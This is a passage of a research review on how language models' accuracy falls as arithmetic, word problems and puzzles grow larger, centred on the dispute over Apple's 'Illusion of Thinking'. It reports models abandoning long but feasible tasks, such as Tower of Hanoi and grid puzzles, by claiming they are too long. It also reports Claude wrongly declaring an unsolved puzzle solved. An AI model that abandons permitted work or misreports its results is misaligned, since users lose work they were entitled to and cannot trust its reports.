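Round numbers are also common in text. If models do well on 40,000, it could be because the number takes little work or because they have seen it often. A better test would compare numbers such as 47,000, 40,007 and 47,382. The first two have the same load, but 47,000 is surely much more common. If models did equally well on both and worse on 47,382, the amount of work would be the better explanation. If they did much worse on 40,007 than on 47,000, rarity would become a more plausible explanation, although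 zeros at the end are also slightly easier than zeros in the middle.

The table offers some evidence that rarity of format does not explain the errors. People seldom write multiplication problems with large numbers in words, yet most models did almost as well with number words as with numerals, and only Grok 4.20 did noticeably worse. A model may convert the words into digits first, in which case the calculation is no less familiar. Even so, a larger load hurt performance much more than the unusual format did.

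The load is also flawed because it ignores how the digits are divided between the two numbers. A two-digit number times a four-digit number has the same load as a product of two three-digit numbers, if none of the digits are zero. Each kind of problem also has 810,000 possible pairs. In *Close enough?*, Gemma 4 E2B answered without written steps and got 11.6% of the two-by-four-digit problems right, but only 2.6% of the three-by-three-digit ones. The three-by-three-digit problems need nine single-digit products instead of eight, which seems too small a difference to explain the gap. Larger carries may contribute, because the middle column has three products to add instead of two. Two-digit multipliers may also be more common in the training data, but the study did not measure how common either kind of problem is.

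### Very long products

In Balter and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the other models. It made no mistakes at loads of up to 100, which includes products of two five-digit numbers. In further trials, it began to make mistakes at a load of around 360, as in 1632178320 × 5683473970, where each ten-digit number has one zero. It wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the others and took over an hour on a set of problems that they finished in minutes. This extra written work probably explains most of its advantage. If so, the other models failed at five digits more because they wrote too little than because of any limit on what such models can learn from their training data.

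Asking a model for written steps does not by itself keep it accurate on longer numbers. *Beyond Accuracy*, the algebra study from April 2026, prompted seven models to multiply numbers with 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 15 digits step by step. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% up to eight digits, but all seven models scored 0% at fifteen. These are older or mid-sized models, and the study used only 50 problems per length.

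The scores also don't measure exact multiplication, because any answer within 0.5% of the correct one counted as right. A score of 100% at eight digits may therefore overstate what the models can do, since a good estimate would pass. The same tolerance makes the failure at fifteen digits more striking. One of the fifteen-digit problems was 492950566229566 × 177454928531585. Multiplying 4.93 by 1.77 and adding the right number of zeros gives an answer within 0.3%. The models failed even by this loose standard, perhaps because they lost or added a digit along the way, which makes an answer wrong by a factor of ten.

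The study says that large numbers are manageable in addition, but it varied number length only in multiplication. Bie and colleagues' results on sums are better evidence, and they show errors in addition too, at greater lengths. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that Gemini Pro's errors on sums followed a regular pattern only when the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit method, which suggests that the model may otherwise use different methods at different lengths.

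None of these sweeps includes the leading models of late 2026. The results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest that the length at which models fail has been rising quickly, whether or not they write out their steps.

### Word problems with larger numbers

To solve a word problem, a model has to choose which calculations to do and then do them. Larger numbers make the calculations longer but do not change which ones are needed. If a model starts to choose the wrong calculations when the numbers grow, the longer arithmetic does not obviously explain why.

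Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025) tested this in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* with 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. In one question, Judy teaches 5 dance classes every weekday and 8 on Saturday. In the most extreme version, she teaches 3,124,213 classes every weekday and 7,832,129 on Saturday. The researchers used six levels of number size, with 5,000 problems at each level. The first level replaced each number with another of the same length, and the sixth used numbers between 1 and 10 million. In multiplications, they enlarged only one of the numbers to keep the answers manageable.

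To separate the two kinds of error, they had GPT-4o turn each wrong solution into a short program that followed the same reasoning, and then ran the program. If it gave the right answer, the model had chosen the right calculations and made a slip in arithmetic or in copying a number. If the program's answer was also wrong, the model had set up the problem incorrectly. A solution with both kinds of error counts as a set-up error. These are some of the results from February 2025, in percent of all answers:

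| Model | Set-up errors, same length | Set-up errors, 1–10 million | Calculation errors, same length | Calculation errors, 1–10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3 | 38.5 | 3.6 | 37.2 |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1 | 19.1 | 4.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5 | 19.4 | 1.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5 | 17.3 | 0.5 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.1 | 5.2 |
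| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the added errors were calculation errors, but set-up errors also rose in every model except GPT-4o and o3-mini. In a manual check, the grading method misjudged 3 of 200 answers. That might account for part of the smaller increases, but not for the 14-point increase in Gemma 2 2B.

Shrestha and colleagues suspect that the models trained mostly on problems with small numbers. In GSM8K, 94.9% of the numbers are below 1,000. Set-up errors also generally rose more over the first three levels than over the last three, as we would expect if all numbers above some size were about equally unfamiliar. But the researchers didn't have the training data to check this, and the larger numbers could cause errors in other ways. They make some problems absurd, such as one with three million dance classes a day, which might confuse a model whatever its experience with large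 numbers. They also fill the solution with more digits, which could make it harder to keep track of the plan.

Gemma 2 2B could still find the right method when the numbers were large. With one attempt per question, it found a correct set-up for 74 of the 100 questions at the first level and 59 at the sixth. With 48 attempts, it found one at least once for 92 questions at the first level and 94 at the sixth. Large numbers made the right method less likely on any one attempt, which fits the weak form of the rarity hypothesis. The reasoning model o3-mini kept its accuracy but used about twice as many tokens, 580 per answer at the sixth level against 288 at the first, partly because long numbers take more tokens to write.

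Shrestha and colleagues also took calculations that models had got wrong in word problems at the first two levels and gave them to the models without the word problem. The models did much better, and the researchers suggest that the models had memorized arithmetic mainly in this form. However, the researchers retested only calculations that the models had already failed, so some improvement was likely with any change of wording.

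The numbers in test questions can also get larger without anyone intending it. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) took 100 GSM8K questions and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The 25 models it tested did consistently worse on the new versions, and many readers took this as evidence that language models recall solutions rather than reason. The paper stated that the range of numbers had not increased significantly, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions had larger numbers.

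They retested 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy in only eight. To find out how much of the change came from larger numbers, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, so that each extra digit adds about 1. After they took this total into account, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models. The total measures size and rarity together, so the analysis can't show which of the two affected accuracy.

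Długosz and colleagues then had the eight models write a short Python program instead of calculating the answer. With programs, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect on accuracy. Larger numbers in this range therefore seem to have caused mainly arithmetic errors, since a model that set up the problem wrongly would also write the wrong program. Shrestha and colleagues found more set-up errors, but their numbers went up to 10 million, far beyond those in *GSM-Symbolic*. Both studies tested mostly small models from 2024 or earlier. The two strongest models that Shrestha and colleagues tested made barely more set-up errors with numbers in the millions than with small ones.

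## The dispute over Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing

Adding disks or people makes a puzzle larger, but how much harder it becomes depends on the rules. The best-known study of how models perform as puzzles grow is *The Illusion of Thinking* by Shojaee and colleagues, which Apple released in June 2025. They presented it at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and in November 2025 posted a revised version in which they respond to critics. Much of the dispute has been about whether the tests were fair. The dispute matters for the rarity hypothesis because Shojaee and colleagues used rarity to explain one of their strangest results.

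### The Apple experiments

Shojaee and colleagues tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. The number of moves grows at very different rates in the four puzzles, and accuracy collapsed at very different points:

| Puzzle | Size parameter *n* | Moves needed | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks | 2^*n* − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
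| Checker Jumping | Checkers on each side | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 a side (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Pairs of actor and agent | Roughly proportional to *n* | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Blocks | Roughly proportional to *n* | 30 blocks |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "extended thinking", and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's output. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator carried out the moves one by one, and an answer counted as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. The solution did not have to be the shortest.

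Each model had 25 attempts at each size. That is enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too few to locate it precisely, because a model that fails all 25 could still have a true accuracy of about 11%. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, object that the original paper gives no confidence intervals.

On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended thinking matched or outperformed the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model failed on large ones. For example, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, and its accuracy collapsed with nine.

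The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, however, the chains became shorter again, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same number of disks as before. They conclude that the models have trouble carrying out a method, not just finding one.

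However, the models probably already knew this method. In an example from the paper, Claude recites it while solving a puzzle with two disks. Shojaee and colleagues responded to this criticism by repeating the experiment with Checker Jumping, whose solution is less familiar, and again found no improvement. But the method they supplied for Checker Jumping is a search that tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution by trial and error.

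### The rarity argument

Claude often made its first error around move 100 in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but made it as early as move 4 in River Crossing with three pairs. This contrast led Shojaee and colleagues to suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are probably "scarce on the web", so models may seldom have seen or memorized them. They did not count examples on the web or in any training data.

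They also consider whether River Crossing is harder because it offers more possible moves at each turn. They reject this explanation for small puzzles, since there are far fewer possible sequences of 11 River Crossing moves than of 255 Tower of Hanoi moves. That comparison would matter if a model had to search through the sequences, but in Tower of Hanoi a simple rule gives every move.

The claim about the web is also doubtful. The traditional puzzle about jealous husbands has three couples and a boat for two, the same instance that Claude failed. The version with actors and agents may well be rare, but because of its wording rather than its size. A researcher could test whether the wording matters by giving a model the three-pair puzzle under both descriptions. The moves would be identical, so a large gap would be good evidence that unfamiliar wording lowers accuracy.

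One of the paper's examples suggests that Claude had trouble applying the rules. With only two pairs, it rejected several legal moves as violations, then made an illegal one and said it had solved the puzzle. The standard prompt for River Crossing includes a correct solution for two pairs, to show the answer format. If Claude had this prompt, it failed the puzzle even though it had been given the solution, so a lack of examples to memorize can't be the whole explanation. Unfamiliar wording might still have made the rules harder to apply.

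### Different errors on the same moves

One comparison in the Tower of Hanoi results could be more useful for testing the effect of rarity. Shojaee and colleagues report that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but made more than 100 correct moves with 10. They take this as a sign that the models apply their methods inconsistently at different puzzle sizes.

The shortest solution to the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi begins with the complete ten-disk solution, which takes 1,023 moves. To move 12 disks to the third peg, a player must first move the top 11 to the second peg, and to do that must first move the top ten to the third peg. The two largest disks stay in place during those 1,023 moves.

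If models reliably failed earlier with 12 disks, the cause would have to be something about the stated size, such as the rarity of 12-disk puzzles in the training data or a tendency to give up on long tasks. More steps or harder steps could not explain an earlier failure.

But occasional cases of this are weak evidence. If every move had a 1% chance of going wrong, about 39% of attempts would fail within 50 moves and about 37% would get past 100, whatever the number of disks. A proper test would compare the average position of the first error over many attempts at each size. It would also need to record legal moves in the wrong direction, because Apple's simulator stops at the first illegal move, which may come well after the model's first mistake.

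### Output limits

The most common criticism was that the models reached their output token limit before they could finish. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a version of the comment on the Apple paper discussed earlier, estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens. A 12-disk solution would then take about 41,000 tokens, which fits within the 64,000-token limit, but a 13-disk solution would take about 82,000. Failures with 13 or more disks are therefore not evidence of how well a model reasons.

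An earlier version of Lawsen's criticism was stronger. It assumed that the models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step, in which case they would have run out of tokens beyond six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation. He acknowledges that most models collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit.

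In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also point out that the first error usually comes long before the end of the solution. Khan and colleagues note that the chain of thought also uses about 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately complex puzzles. Even with 20,000 tokens of reasoning, a 12-disk answer would just fit within the token limit.

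*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also asked models for complete Tower of Hanoi solutions, with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and reports that no answer was cut short. However, a limit can affect a model that never reaches it. Lawsen quotes a model that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". His revised argument is that models often stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

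### Giving up on long solutions

In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six models 30 Tower of Hanoi problems at each size, up to 12 disks, and the solutions all fit within the models' output limits. A panel of language models then searched the chains of thought for statements that the task was too long or complex to finish. A failure counted as giving up if the model abandoned the task with such a statement, and as a real error if it attempted a solution and got it wrong.

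| Model | Failures from giving up (%) | Failures from real errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4 | 26.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| o4-mini | 19.7 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7 | 89.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1 | 94.9 |

The top two models are the main reasoning models in Apple's study, and they gave up on nearly all of the largest puzzles. Many of the failures Apple recorded were therefore probably cases of giving up too. The early errors that Shojaee and colleagues cite don't rule this out, because a model that has stopped working through the puzzle may still write down a careless list of moves. Giving up explains a much smaller share of the other models' failures, especially those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

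When models expressed this worry, they overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, and otherwise they underestimated by 19%. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower when the worry appeared, after accounting for the model and the number of disks. But the worry did not necessarily cause the lower accuracy, because a model may express it when an attempt is already going badly.

A training experiment gives better evidence about cause. Igbinedion and colleagues trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on correct solutions in which the chain of thought never expressed the worry. They used puzzles with even numbers of disks for training and odd numbers for testing. With seven disks, the detected rate of worry fell from 63% to 34%, but the number of problems solved only rose from one in 30 to two. This model therefore probably failed most seven-disk problems for reasons other than giving up.

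### Why the chain of thought gets shorter

Giving up also offers a simple explanation for why the chains of thought get shorter near the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues see the shortening as a sign of a fundamental limit on how models scale up their reasoning, while Khan and colleagues compare it to a person sensibly abandoning a hopeless task.

The length of the answer can't be the only reason for the decline. Shojaee and colleagues tested three reasoning models on four puzzles and found the decline in most of the twelve combinations. Only three combinations involve the Tower of Hanoi, so the decline must also have occurred in puzzles with much shorter solutions.

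Newer models sometimes show a similar pattern on mathematics problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted problems into four difficulty levels. From the easiest level to the hardest, the average length of failed attempts fell from 101,700 to 73,900 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper suggests that models abandon individual lines of reasoning more quickly on harder problems. But over all attempts, Kimi K2.6 used slightly more tokens at the hardest level than at the easiest.

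Models could also write a shorter chain of thought because a problem is unfamiliar, as the rarity hypothesis might suggest. These results can't show whether they do, because the larger or harder problems differ in more than familiarity.

### Asking for a few moves at a time

If long answers are the problem, a model should do better when it only has to write a few moves at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for a fixed number of moves, then started the next request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten.

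The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Its answers were short, so the output limit can't have been the cause. The replication also tested two copies of the model taking turns, which worked even worse, with trouble starting at four disks. In most trials the copies made no illegal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. They kept using many tokens even on the larger puzzles, so a model can fail without cutting its reasoning short.

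*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) later divided the task differently, and its models solved a Tower of Hanoi that takes about a million moves. Each request was for a single move and included a rule for finding it. The rule was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that didn't involve it.

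Hardly any of the positions in such a long solution can have appeared in the training data. A model can therefore find the right move in rare positions if it has a simple rule that works at every size. Some attempts still failed, such as one at step 539,011 that went in circles until it ran out of tokens, so the system had to be able to recover from bad attempts.

The rule may also explain why the method in Apple's prompt did not help. Apple's method repeatedly splits the puzzle into smaller ones, so a model solving a ten-disk puzzle has to keep track of up to ten unfinished tasks. With the rule in the million-move experiment, a model only needs the previous move and the current position.

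### Impossible River Crossing puzzles

Apple's original River Crossing test included puzzles with no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for up to three pairs and a three-person boat for four or more. Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs can't cross in a three-person boat, and that the test counted every answer to these puzzles as a failure.

According to the replication, at most three pairs can cross with a two-person boat and at most five with a three-person boat (2*k* − 1 pairs for a boat that holds *k* people), while any number can cross with a four-person boat. Mannem and colleagues found the same limits when they prepared their own puzzles, and confirmed that a four-person boat worked at every size they tested, up to ten pairs.

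The revised Apple paper includes only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues explain that the best boat size becomes four from six pairs onward, which changes the puzzle considerably and makes it less suitable for testing planning. This explanation is odd because the removed puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues are right, however, that removing them does not affect the failure with three pairs, on which their rarity argument depends.

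Lawsen also says that models scored zero for correctly recognizing that the puzzles were impossible. Models may have recognized this in some answers, but a model can call a puzzle impossible without having worked it out. Khan and colleagues found that o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes called solvable puzzles impossible, including the one with five pairs and a three-person boat.

### A hundred pairs in a four-person boat

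When the replication used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than Apple's results would suggest. According to the abstract, it solved puzzles with over 100 pairs, but the largest puzzle in the results has exactly 100. Each combination of pairs and boat size again had ten trials.

A puzzle with 100 pairs is surely much rarer in training data than one with three. If rarity were enough to make a model fail, this puzzle should have been among the hardest. But the boat held four people, and that makes the puzzle easy. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back with the boat, and the same thing happens again until everyone is across. No actor is ever separated from their own agent, so the safety rule can never be broken. Each round trip takes one more pair across, and the last trip takes two. For *n* pairs, this gives

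(*n* − 1) + (*n* − 2) = 2*n* − 3 crossings,

or 197 for 100 pairs.

The hardest puzzles were those with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, which can't carry two complete pairs at once. Five pairs can cross in 11 trips, as many as three pairs need with a two-person boat. These three cases show how little size has to do with the result:

| Pairs | Boat holds | Crossings | Likely frequency in training data | Result for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
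|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 11 | Most common, as the traditional puzzle | Easy |
| 5 | 3 | 11 | Less common | Hardest |
| 100 | 4 | 197 | Extremely rare | Easy |

Neither rarity nor the number of crossings can explain why the middle case was the hardest. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest that it has very few solutions, each requiring precise planning. They also say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat have more solutions and are easier, but by their own rule those puzzles have no solutions.

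The success with 100 pairs is good evidence against the idea that a model fails on any instance much larger than those it has seen. With a four-person boat, larger puzzles are rarer and take more steps, but each step is just as simple, and Gemini's accuracy did not steadily decline as the puzzles grew. Rarity could still reduce accuracy on harder puzzles. It could also have a small effect on these puzzles, since ten trials are too few to detect a small drop.

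Gemini also easily solved the puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat, although the prompts were close to Apple's. If such puzzles were scarce on the web, they would presumably have been scarce in Google's training data too. Gemini may have been a better model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or Google may have trained it on generated puzzles.

Models don't always find the repeated pattern right away. Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o and o4-mini access to Python and asked them to get 20 pairs across in a four-person boat. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and gave an invalid answer. The first plan from o4-mini also failed, but the model detected the failure by simulating the crossings and then found a method that kept the pairs together. These were individual conversations, so they don't show how often either model would succeed.

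With Python, both models also solved the puzzles with four and five pairs and a three-person boat, usually by running a program that searched the possible crossings. Khan and colleagues conclude that Apple's tests measured the lack of tools more than any limit on reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning itself, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. Their objection is fair for a test of rarity, because a familiar program can solve a puzzle of any size, and a model that uses one may never have to deal with the unfamiliar instance.

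### Checks before running a sweep

A tester should first confirm that every puzzle has a solution. In River Crossing, each person and the boat can be on either side, so *n* pairs have 2^(2*n* + 1) possible arrangements, many of them unsafe. That is 2,048 for five pairs and about two million for ten, few enough for a program to check them all. For larger puzzles, a known pattern of moves, such as the one for the four-person boat, can serve as proof that a solution exists.

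Next, the tester can check whether the answer fits within the token limit by multiplying the number of moves by the tokens per move and adding generous room for the chain of thought. The tester can then leave out any puzzle size that exceeds the limit. Recording how many tokens each answer used also makes it easy to find answers that ran out of room.

Testers should report results with and without tools separately. If a model can run code, they should save the code as well as the answer, to see whether the model worked through the puzzle or ran a standard program.

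The grader has to check every move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a River Crossing grader that rejects empty or overloaded boats, passengers who are on the wrong bank, and unsafe groups. This check shows whether a solution is valid, but not why a model failed to give one. The tester should therefore count illegal moves, unfinished solutions, answers that hit the output limit, refusals, and claims that the puzzle is impossible separately. With a three-person boat, such claims are correct for six pairs but wrong for five.

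## Size sweeps on other puzzles and newer models

Accuracy also falls as problems get larger on many tasks that Apple did not test, from counting words to planning journeys. Newer models tend to fail only at larger sizes, and in one sweep from October 2026 the three strongest models did not fail at all. None of these studies counted how often problems of each size occur in training data. Most of them therefore show that size affects accuracy but do not establish why, though a few compared familiar and unfamiliar versions of problems of the same size.

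### Simple tasks made longer

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, generated problems that a person would find tedious but easy. They usually used 20 random problems per setting, and they describe no use of tools. These are some of their results, in percent:

| Task | o1 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 3 27B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
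| Count one word in a short paragraph | 100 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 100 |
| Count six words in a longer paragraph | 95 | 30 | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Evaluate a logical formula, 4 levels deep | 100 | 75 | 100 | 95 | 98 |
| Evaluate a logical formula, 12 levels deep | 35 | 17 | 35 | 33 | 35 |
| Plan a trip to 5 of 10 cities | 100 | 34 | 90 | 5 | 70 |
| Plan a trip to 8 of 20 cities | 75 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

A counting or travel problem was considered solved if the model got it right at least once in five attempts. In the logic task, the model had to pick which of four settings makes the formula true, so guessing would score 25%. Each extra level can double a formula's length, so a formula with 12 levels can be up to 256 times as long as one with four. The reasoning model o1 did well on all the counting problems in the table, but it scored below 40% when it had to count three or more words in much longer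 texts.

Malek and colleagues say that the larger problems are more tedious but not more difficult, and they attribute many of the failures to accumulated errors. Longer problems can also lower accuracy even when the added text requires no extra calculation. When they mixed 60 irrelevant sentences into word problems that already mentioned four irrelevant people, DeepSeek-R1's score dropped from 65% to 25%.

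One of their experiments comes close to the two-by-two design described earlier. The models had to find the negation of a logical formula among four options, and the parts of the formula had single letters, film-related words or random strings of 20 characters as names. The researchers assume that letters are the usual format in training data, though they did not count. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 15% on the smallest formulas whatever the names, which is below the level of guessing and suggests a fault in the test. The averages for the other six models are:

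| Names in the formula | 4 levels (%) | 8 levels (%) | 12 levels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 90 | 81 | 63 |
| Film words | 90 | 75 | 57 |
| Random strings | 90 | 70 | 55 |

Unfamiliar names made no difference on small formulas but lowered accuracy on larger ones. This fits the rarity hypothesis, but random strings are also harder to copy, and models often shortened them to single letters, which added another chance for error. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no drop at 12 levels, scoring 82% with both letters and random strings.

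### Nine puzzles with adjustable size

In April 2026, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* extended Apple's approach to nine puzzles. Six models attempted each puzzle at five or six levels of difficulty, and a program checked their answers. The study left tools to future work. One of the puzzles was *Boolean satisfiability*, in which the solver has to set variables to true or false so that every one of a list of conditions, called clauses, holds. Results for five of the puzzles show how much the point of failure varied:

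| Puzzle | What the levels change | Low levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring water with two jugs | Jug capacities and target amount | All models solved levels 1–3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5 |
| Boolean satisfiability | Variables and clauses | All solved levels 1–2 | Most failed from level 3, but GPT-5 Pro solved every level up to 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | Number of scrambling turns | All solved levels 1–3 | Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
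| Colouring a network | Points, links and colours | Most did well on levels 1–3 | Only Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed accurate at middle levels |
| Sudoku | Empty cells and how tightly the clues restrict them | Only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro solved level 1 | None solved any |

Averaged over all models and puzzles, the steepest drop came between levels 3 and 4. But the researchers chose the levels by judgement, so that step may not be the same size in the water puzzle as in the Rubik's Cube. They also don't state how many attempts each model had at each level, so an isolated success such as DeepSeek's on the cube may be partly luck.

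The newer models were clearly better overall. GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed earlier on most puzzles. The ranking varied by puzzle, though. DeepSeek V3.2 solved the hardest cube but failed early on several other puzzles.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* attributes the failures to heuristics that do not scale. It did not measure rarity, and it notes that some of the puzzles may have been in the training data. Rarity of size does not easily explain the Sudoku result, because Sudoku is one of the most common puzzles in print and online and its standard grid always has 81 cells. The prompts gave the grid as a single string of 81 characters, which may have contributed to the failure.

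### Grid puzzles in three sizes

The way a prompt presents a grid can matter as much as the size of the grid. Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026), in *TopoBench*, tested nine models on six kinds of grid puzzle, with 50 puzzles of each kind at each of three difficulty levels. Most boards grew from 5 × 5 to 7 × 7 to 10 × 10. The models could write up to 100,000 tokens but could not run code. GPT-5 mini did best:

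| Puzzle | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: shade cells to match the clues for each row and column | 92 | 90 | 44 |
| Bridges: connect numbered islands | 90 | 72 | 44 |
| Undead: place monsters seen directly or in mirrors | 88 | 80 | 52 |
| Flow Free: join matching dots without crossing paths | 66 | 22 | 2 |
| Galaxies: divide the grid into symmetrical regions | 58 | 0 | 0 |
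| Loopy: draw a single closed loop | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 71 | 44 | 24 |

Gemini 3 Flash fell from 60% to 9% on average, and DeepSeek V3.2 from 58% to 10%. These drops can't be attributed to board size alone, because Maniparambil and colleagues deliberately made the harder puzzles require deeper chains of deduction too. They did not measure rarity.

They then gave the models the same puzzles with each board written as integers separated by commas. The original prompts drew the boards in text characters, and two rows of equal length can take up different numbers of tokens when drawn that way. The integer format lines the cells up. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on Bridges, averaged over the three levels, from 58% to 95%. The puzzles and their sizes had not changed, so many of the original failures must have come from misreading the board. But on Undead, the integer format lowered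 DeepSeek's accuracy from 44% to 18%.

DeepSeek did slightly better on hard Bridges puzzles when software kept track of the board. It solved 40% of the 50 puzzles by itself and 50% when the software reported the legal moves and the number of bridges each island still needed. The difference is only five puzzles, which could be chance.

In its chains of thought, DeepSeek tended to give up, as other models did on the Tower of Hanoi. It did so explicitly in 76% of 455 failed attempts, but never before writing 22,000 tokens. To test which errors lower accuracy, the researchers gave DeepSeek the start of a correct solution, inserted an error and let it continue. Starting it down a wrong path lowered accuracy on Bridges by about 21 points, and a single broken rule lowered it by about 11. Repetition appeared in a third of the failures, but making DeepSeek repeat earlier work had no measurable effect,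 so a common feature of failed attempts is not necessarily their cause.

### Why size is a poor measure of difficulty

Suppose a player has to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. A chain of 1,000 points is easy because the player can alternate two colours. A tangled network of 30 points with barely enough colours may take a long search, because an early choice that looks harmless can make the last few points impossible to colour. The difficulty depends on how the constraints interact, which is hard to judge from the number of points.

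Difficulty also depends on the solver's method. Anyone who counts can see at once that eight pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only seven holes. A standard satisfiability solver tries out assignments instead of counting, and the number of dead ends it reaches on this problem rises from 7 with four pigeons to 7,100 with eight.

*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) measured how well length predicts difficulty for language models on 300 logic puzzles, with five short, five medium and five long puzzles of each of 20 kinds. The number of moves in the solution explained 9% of the variation in difficulty, while how far the solution could be compressed, a rough measure of how repetitive it is, explained 39%. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that some of the easier problem types in a test of logical proofs had the larger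 instances.

Waugh did not measure rarity either, but one comparison limits how much rarity can explain. GPT-5.2 solved 0.3% of the 300 puzzles without reasoning and 27% at its highest reasoning setting. If both settings use the same trained model, the puzzles were equally rare in its training data both times. Nearly all the puzzles it solved at the highest setting were therefore ones it had failed for lack of reasoning, however rare they were. Tools also helped GPT-5.2, which solved 20% of 84 puzzles in a single answer and 56% of the same puzzles when it could make moves and check the board for broken rules.

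Size does affect performance on some constraint puzzles. Beyer and Reed (2025), in *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning*, generated 4,250 zebra puzzles in 42 sizes and varied clue difficulty separately. They tested open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, without tools, and concluded that performance depends mainly on the number of items in the puzzle.

Their scoring exaggerates the effect. They gave credit for each correctly placed item, and random guessing places half the items correctly with two positions but only a seventh with seven. In puzzles with three categories, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 fell from 62% with two positions to 16% with seven, but its lead over guessing fell only from 12 points to 2.

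Beyer and Reed expected no effect from training data because the puzzles were new. Using new puzzles rules out memorized answers, but puzzles of that size could still be rare in the training data.

### Problems that are hard for a solver

If size is a poor guide to difficulty, researchers could instead measure how much work a conventional solver has to do. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) tested whether that measure predicts when language models fail.

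Researchers often describe satisfiability problems by their *density*, the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. Random problems tend to be hardest around a particular density, called the critical density, because problems with fewer clauses per variable have many solutions and those with more soon lead to a contradiction. A model that does badly near the critical density might do so because of the density itself or because the search is harder there.

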